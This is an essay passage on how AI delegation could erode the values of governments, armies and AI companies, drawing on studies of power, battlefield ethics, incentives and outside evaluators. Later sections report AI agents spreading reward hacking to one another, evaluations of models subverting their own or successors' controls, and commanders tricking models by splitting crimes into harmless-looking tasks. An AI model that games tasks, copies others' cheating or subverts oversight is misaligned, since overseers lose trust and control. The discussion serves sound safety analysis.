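In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested whether the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, which is how important being fair, caring and honest is to their sense of who they are. Students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, and then took up to ten points each from a shared pool. More points gave a student a better chance of a cash prize, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. After writing about power, those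 with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

This evidence suggests that power amplifies the character a person already has. But the experiment was small and used the same kind of recall task whose results have been hard to replicate. Its result also seems to conflict with Bendahan's finding about honest leaders, although the two teams measured different traits and neither studied anything like ten years in office.

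Power may also attract people who are already corrupt. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who cheated more in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. But in Denmark, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that honest students were more drawn to public service. One likely reason is that a dishonest official can expect to make much more from the job in India than in Denmark. If so, an office with an obedient workforce and no real oversight would attract more dishonest candidates, even if it didn't change the people who held it.

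*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns of both possibilities. People who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and well-meaning people whose power is secure lose their incentive to keep serving others. The loss of that incentive does not depend on the psychology of power, so it would remain a concern even if none of these experiments replicated.

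### A government that needs nobody

A hypothetical government, with ministers no worse than today's, wins a fair election and sincerely wants to help people. Over ten years it replaces its officials, police and soldiers with AI systems that do whatever the cabinet decides. AI companies pay nearly all the taxes, and no rival at home or abroad can threaten the government.

At first, life would probably improve, because members of an institution who can resist orders protect its bad customs as well as its good ones. Without that resistance, benefits would arrive on time, the police would take no bribes, and a ban on torture would hold, unlike the one that French soldiers in Algeria ignored after 1959.

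A cabinet decides to flood a valley for a reservoir. In the past, a surveyor who thought the compensation unfair might have told a newspaper, and the police might have been slow to drag an elderly couple from their house. The minister would have heard about both. Now that AI does this work, the evictions take a morning, and she reads an accurate report that everything went to plan. She has lost a source of information about what her decisions do to people, though she is no crueller than before. She also no longer has to persuade the people who used to carry those decisions out.

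The cabinet spends less time discussing the next valley. After several such projects, it may come to see residents' objections as a routine downside, and it may promote the ministers who finish on time. The values the government acts on would then have changed without anyone seizing power or wanting the change. When these ministers retire, their successors will be people who wanted the job in its new form.

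Security might also make the government gentler. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that rulers who cannot lose power would have less reason to censor or torture, but does not find it very convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain. The history of Algeria gives the idea some support, because systematic torture spread there when the army feared it was losing. A government that nobody can threaten has no need to jail its critics, though it can also ignore them.

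A real government would have competitors. Three American companies are still competing for the lead in AI, and Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead of the rest. Rivals would limit what a government could do to them, but they would give its own citizens less protection. Kulveit and colleagues think competition makes matters worse, because states and companies that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. Competition protects citizens mainly when they can take their skills and taxes to another country, and in the imagined case neither would be worth much.

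Law is a better answer, at least in an established democracy. Parliament could require human police officers, courts could block the evictions, and voters could dismiss the government. 80,000 Hours points out that voters, journalists and civil society would also fight to keep their influence if they could see they were losing it. Forethought adds that some limits are hard for a government to remove alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies its AI. However, the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can apply.

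A court's judgment takes effect because officials carry it out. If those officials are AI systems that answer to the cabinet, the judgment takes effect only if the cabinet chooses to comply. Many ministers would, because they believe in the rule of law or cannot imagine doing otherwise. But the law would then restrain them only as long as they kept those values, and there would be fewer people around them to object if the values weakened. Laws that Parliament passed while human officials were still there to enforce them would have a better chance of restraining the cabinet.

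The AI systems might also have values of their own and refuse the order. Copies of one model would all make the same choice, as the 50 people in the example would if they all copied the first. Either every copy would carry out an unlawful order, however many copies it needed, or every copy would refuse and the commander could not find a more obedient one. The outcome would depend on what the developers had trained the model to refuse and on whether the cabinet could have it retrained.

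## Keeping human values stable as delegation grows

An institution that delegates more to machines can still try to protect the four things that support its values: its members, their practice, the limits on them and the people they answer to. Armies, governments and AI companies have tried measures to protect all four, but researchers have properly tested only a few of those measures.

### Ethics training in the middle of a war

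Surveys in 2006 and 2007 found that fewer than half of American soldiers in Iraq would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. About one in seven admitted damaging private property unnecessarily. The general commanding the forces in central Iraq therefore ordered an ethics course for everyone under him. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied the course's effect on a brigade of about 3,500.

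The course took 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed in small groups how to treat civilians and the wounded, and when to report a comrade. Each leader taught the leaders directly below them, so most soldiers were taught by someone they fought alongside. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers early in the deployment with those from 421 soldiers three to four months after the course.

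| Soldiers who said they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |
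| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. They are large for such a short course, but more than a third of the soldiers still did not say they would report a killing.

The whole brigade took the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Soldiers may also have answered less honestly because their commanders had just told them the right answers. Warner and colleagues would have expected misconduct to get worse without the course, since it usually rises with combat and time in the war zone. But the months before the second survey may have been quieter. The questions about combat covered the whole deployment, and about half of each group had come under attack, although the second group had been in Iraq roughly three times as long. Combat was the strongest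 predictor of misconduct, so less of it in those months could also explain the second survey's results.

Warner and colleagues doubt that the film clips mattered much. They credit the discussions, in which soldiers learned what their leaders expected. Relying on leaders is also the method's main weakness, because it passes on whatever values they have. In the Australian special forces, patrol commanders were allegedly responsible for some of the killings, and a course they taught would have been useless or harmful.

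Ordinary classroom training seems to do less. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, report that about 80% of the American soldiers and marines in an earlier survey had been trained in how to treat civilians, but about a quarter had still faced situations in which they did not know what to do. Stress and lack of sleep make people rely on quick, emotional judgements, so Thompson and Jetly want soldiers to face moral problems during hard field exercises. They make a reasonable case for this but do not test it. Officers who supervise an AI system face different stress, such as a long queue of recommendations and little time. An exercise for them could hide a few unlawful targets in the queue and count how many they catch.

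### Practice, rotation and promotion

If Vallor is right that moral skill needs repeated practice, people should regularly make decisions without AI. Aviation provides some evidence about which skills need practice most. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, but many had trouble recognising a failed instrument or keeping track of their position without the map display. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on such tasks. Cognitive skills seem to decay faster than manual ones, which is worrying for officers whose only remaining job is to evaluate a machine's proposals.

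Working without AI may harm other people. If a targeting system spares bystanders, an army can hardly switch it off in a real war so that its officers can practise. A safer method is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. This would keep them in practice and show how often the two differ. Schmitz and Bryson hold that people who work with AI must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly, which is difficult for someone who has never done the work alone. But recording a judgement takes time, so commanders in a hurry would be tempted to drop this step first.

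Rotation can break up groups whose members protect one another. Klaus Abbink (2004) tested this in a laboratory bribery game. Officials who dealt with a different partner each round took significantly smaller bribes than those who kept the same partner, because a corrupt favour is riskier when the two people may not meet again. The Australian patrols relied on a similar trust among men who served repeated tours together. But these patrols tended to corrupt a lone newcomer, so an army would have to rotate the leaders. Leaders who rotate often also know less about their surroundings and the software they use.

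Promotion rules are more powerful, as a case from Colombia shows. Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers murdered civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat, because their superiors rewarded kills with leave, money and advancement. Colombia's special peace court has counted 6,402 victims. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu et al., 2020) found more of these murders where the courts were weak and where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a high count than generals did, because they still hoped to be promoted to general. Where colonels commanded more of the brigades, the local courts also got worse during these years, and security did not detectably improve.

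In late 2007 the Colombian armed forces began ranking captures and voluntary surrenders above kills. In October 2008, after a scandal over murdered young men from a poor town near Bogotá, the government dismissed 27 officers and soldiers. The murders then fell sharply. Because the two measures came within a year of each other, it is hard to say how much the new ranking achieved on its own.

An army that uses AI could avoid rewarding harm by leaving the number of targets out of promotion decisions. Promotion boards could read a random sample of an officer's decisions, including strikes the officer cancelled. Counting cancelled strikes would be a mistake, because ambitious officers would soon find easy ones to cancel to raise their count.

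### Rules that arrive before the weapon

In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to permanently blind people, before any army had come to depend on them. The ban has largely held. No officers had built careers around these weapons, so no one in the armies had much reason to defend them. But armies also gave up little, because they had many other ways to disable an enemy. The 1930 treaty on submarines also came before the war in which it mattered, but the US Navy dropped it within hours once it became inconvenient.

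People who write rules early also know less about what they are regulating. OpenAI's old ban on military use, for instance, covered harmless uses too. A rule is easier to correct honestly if it states its purpose and sets a date for review by people who do not use the technology.

Forethought proposes several rules that governments could adopt before they have AI soldiers. No one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and the armed forces should buy their systems from several suppliers. Even powerful people have a reason to agree to such rules now, because none of them can be sure who will control the systems later. That reason will weaken as it becomes clearer who is likely to control them. Forethought admits that a strong leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expects some to survive because no leader can remove those alone.

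### Inquiries and people who speak up

Independent inquiries can expose what an institution has hidden, as Brereton's did in Australia, but they usually come after the harm. Governments can also end them early. In 1993 Canadian soldiers in Somalia tortured a teenager, Shidane Arone, to death. The Canadian government appointed an inquiry, then cut it short in 1997 before it had examined everything it was supposed to.

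Inquiries depend on insiders who are willing to talk. In 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former military lawyer, to more than five years in prison for leaking secret documents that journalists used to report on killings in Afghanistan. No court had convicted anyone of the killings. Armies must keep some secrets, so soldiers need an authority outside their chain of command to which they can lawfully take classified evidence.

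A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects AI company staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. Such laws help only while there are staff to protect. If a company's AI systems do most of the work, few people may be able to see that something is wrong.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders observe their work from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that the company has started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's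 call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the redacted material, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December. She said the material could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

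The refusal is awkward for Anthropic but not unreasonable, since publishing the material could speed up the race that worries the committee. A regulator bound to secrecy could solve much of the problem by reading the full report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

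OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

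In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to admit them voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

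Outsiders can make a company correct itself. In May METR (2026) publicly found part of an Anthropic risk report inadequately supported and said it expected a revision. That correction concerned an argument about risk, and it is less clear that evaluators would notice a change in the company's values. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on its models. To study those norms, evaluators would need to see whom the company promotes, which warnings it overrules and what happens to the people who gave them, but the announced work is mostly about models and research.

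Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss those examiners because they have state authority, but an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement or choose friendlier ones.

The White House has made outside auditing somewhat more formal. On 29 September AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

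An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI company's risks are harder to measure than factory emissions, so its auditors can more easily bias their reports to please the company. The accord would be stronger if someone other than the companies assigned and paid the auditors.

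### Can AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

Soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly criminal. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, developers could train the systems to refuse such orders too. This might restore some of the restraint that an institution loses when its leaders no longer need many people's cooperation. Fear of a court martial or of their comrades' contempt can deter soldiers from refusing, but a machine has no such fear. Evaluators could also test the machine with thousands of unlawful orders before an army buys it, which they can't do with soldiers.

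The evidence on whether such training would hold is mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Models also behaved better after training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results in separate audits.

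This suggests that models can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts, and that passing a test is weak evidence that they have. Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, because the successful experiments may have used unusually good methods. But an unlawful order in a real crisis would probably look unlike anything in a model's training, so good behaviour in familiar cases is not enough.

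AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheating did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept doing so in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

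Cheating on a task is much less serious than firing on a crowd, and a model may resist firing far more firmly. Still, these results undermine the hope that many AI agents would restrain a leader as many independent people might. They also resemble the way planting weapons spread among Australian soldiers in Afghanistan. An army could reduce the danger by using models from different developers and hiding each agent's choices from the others, though agents that cannot see one another's work would cooperate less well.

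Even a model that never copies others can refuse a harmful order only if it recognises the harm. A commander could describe peaceful protesters as armed attackers, or split a crime into tasks that each look harmless. A police officer at the scene can see that the crowd has no weapons, but a model planning the operation may have only the commander's account. Refusal would therefore work best if the system could check important facts independently and had to send doubtful orders to someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge.

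Schmitz and Bryson argue that fear of penalties helps keep officials to their duties. Software has no such fear, so a person must remain answerable for what it does. A human officer should not be able to escape blame by pointing out that the AI did not object.

### Who decides what the systems refuse?

If a developer alone sets the limits on a government's use of AI, a private company restricts what an elected government may do, which was the Department of War's complaint about Anthropic. If the government sets them alone, the people the limits are supposed to restrain control them. A legislature has a better claim to set them than either, although it is slow and the head of government often controls its majority.

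Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their published descriptions of how models should behave and in government contracts. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, and would require systems that do AI research to refuse to build secret loyalties into their successors. But a model that refuses only illegal orders will carry out cruel ones that are legal. A model that also applies its own moral standards could stop some of that cruelty, but then whoever trained it would have great influence over public policy without being elected.

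The most defensible list would be short and limited to acts that are already serious crimes when officials commit them, such as shooting peaceful protesters. A legislature could write the list, developers could train their models to follow it, and evaluators could publish how well the models did. Any one of them would then find it difficult to change the list secretly. The list would not have prevented the eviction of the elderly couple in the flooded valley, because that eviction was legal. People who object to a legal policy like that one would still need votes, courts and newspapers.

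### The danger of values that cannot change

An institution's present values are often not worth keeping, though the remedies so far assume that they are. In 1940 the US Army kept Black soldiers in separate units and gave most of them menial work. If the Army had trained AI systems to defend its values permanently, they would have defended segregation too, and might have refused President Truman's order of July 1948 for equal treatment in the armed forces.

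In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in, the fixing of one set of values so firmly that later reflection can no longer change it. Human institutions have seldom fixed their values this firmly, because their members die and their successors have other ideas. AI systems do not age, and developers can copy them exactly, so a government could use them to apply the moral opinions of 2026 for a very long time.

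AI could also make change too easy. Schmitz and Bryson note that scholars now see some of the civil service's slowness as an advantage, because it keeps public life stable when politicians overreact. A cabinet that can retrain all its AI officials overnight loses this protection, and could carry out an extreme policy before anyone had thought it through. Making the values of an institution's AI systems harder to change reduces the risk of drift but increases the risk of lock-in.

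Constitutions offer a partial solution. The German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, which people need in order to correct their other mistakes. Two-thirds majorities can change almost everything else. A government could similarly fix a few things its AI systems must always refuse to do, and allow every other change through a slow, public process. One of these fixed rules could still be wrong, but the risk is smaller than with a complete moral code.

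### Telling moral learning from erosion

An institution that wants to stay open to improving its values needs a way to tell improvement from decay. It helps to ask whether someone argued for a change openly before it took effect, whether the institution could still reverse it, and whether the people it affects would endorse it if they knew the facts.

The desegregation of the US Army mostly passes this test. The labour leader A. Philip Randolph and others had campaigned for it publicly, Truman ordered it publicly, and army leaders openly argued against him. A later president could have revoked the order. Black soldiers had strong reasons to endorse it. But most white soldiers opposed sharing barracks when the change began, and many accepted it only after serving in mixed units during the Korean War. In a simple vote, soldiers would probably have rejected one of the army's best reforms.

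The question about endorsement therefore has to give more weight to people who suffer a serious wrong than to people who lose a privilege, rather than count everyone equally. That weighting requires a moral judgement. The test does not replace moral argument, but it shows where that argument is needed.

The American turn to burning cities fails on all three counts. Because the official policy of precision bombing never changed, nobody had to defend a new one in public. By the summer of 1945 the campaign had become hard to stop, even by directive. Many Americans probably would have endorsed it, but no informed resident of Tokyo would have, which is why the question of endorsement must include the people being bombed.

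Openly announced changes are harder to classify. When Pete Hegseth loosened American rules on the use of force in 2025, he said so plainly, and a successor could write stricter ones. Foreign civilians, who face most of the added danger, had no say. His supporters would reply that the rules also affect American soldiers, who may die if they hesitate. The test doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that openness alone doesn't make a change an improvement.

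AI makes delegation harder to reverse because an institution may no longer have people who can do the work. Israel's Unit 8200 could decide tomorrow to rely on Arabic specialists again, but it would first have to find and train them. An institution could test whether it can still go back by having its current staff do the work the old way for a week each year.
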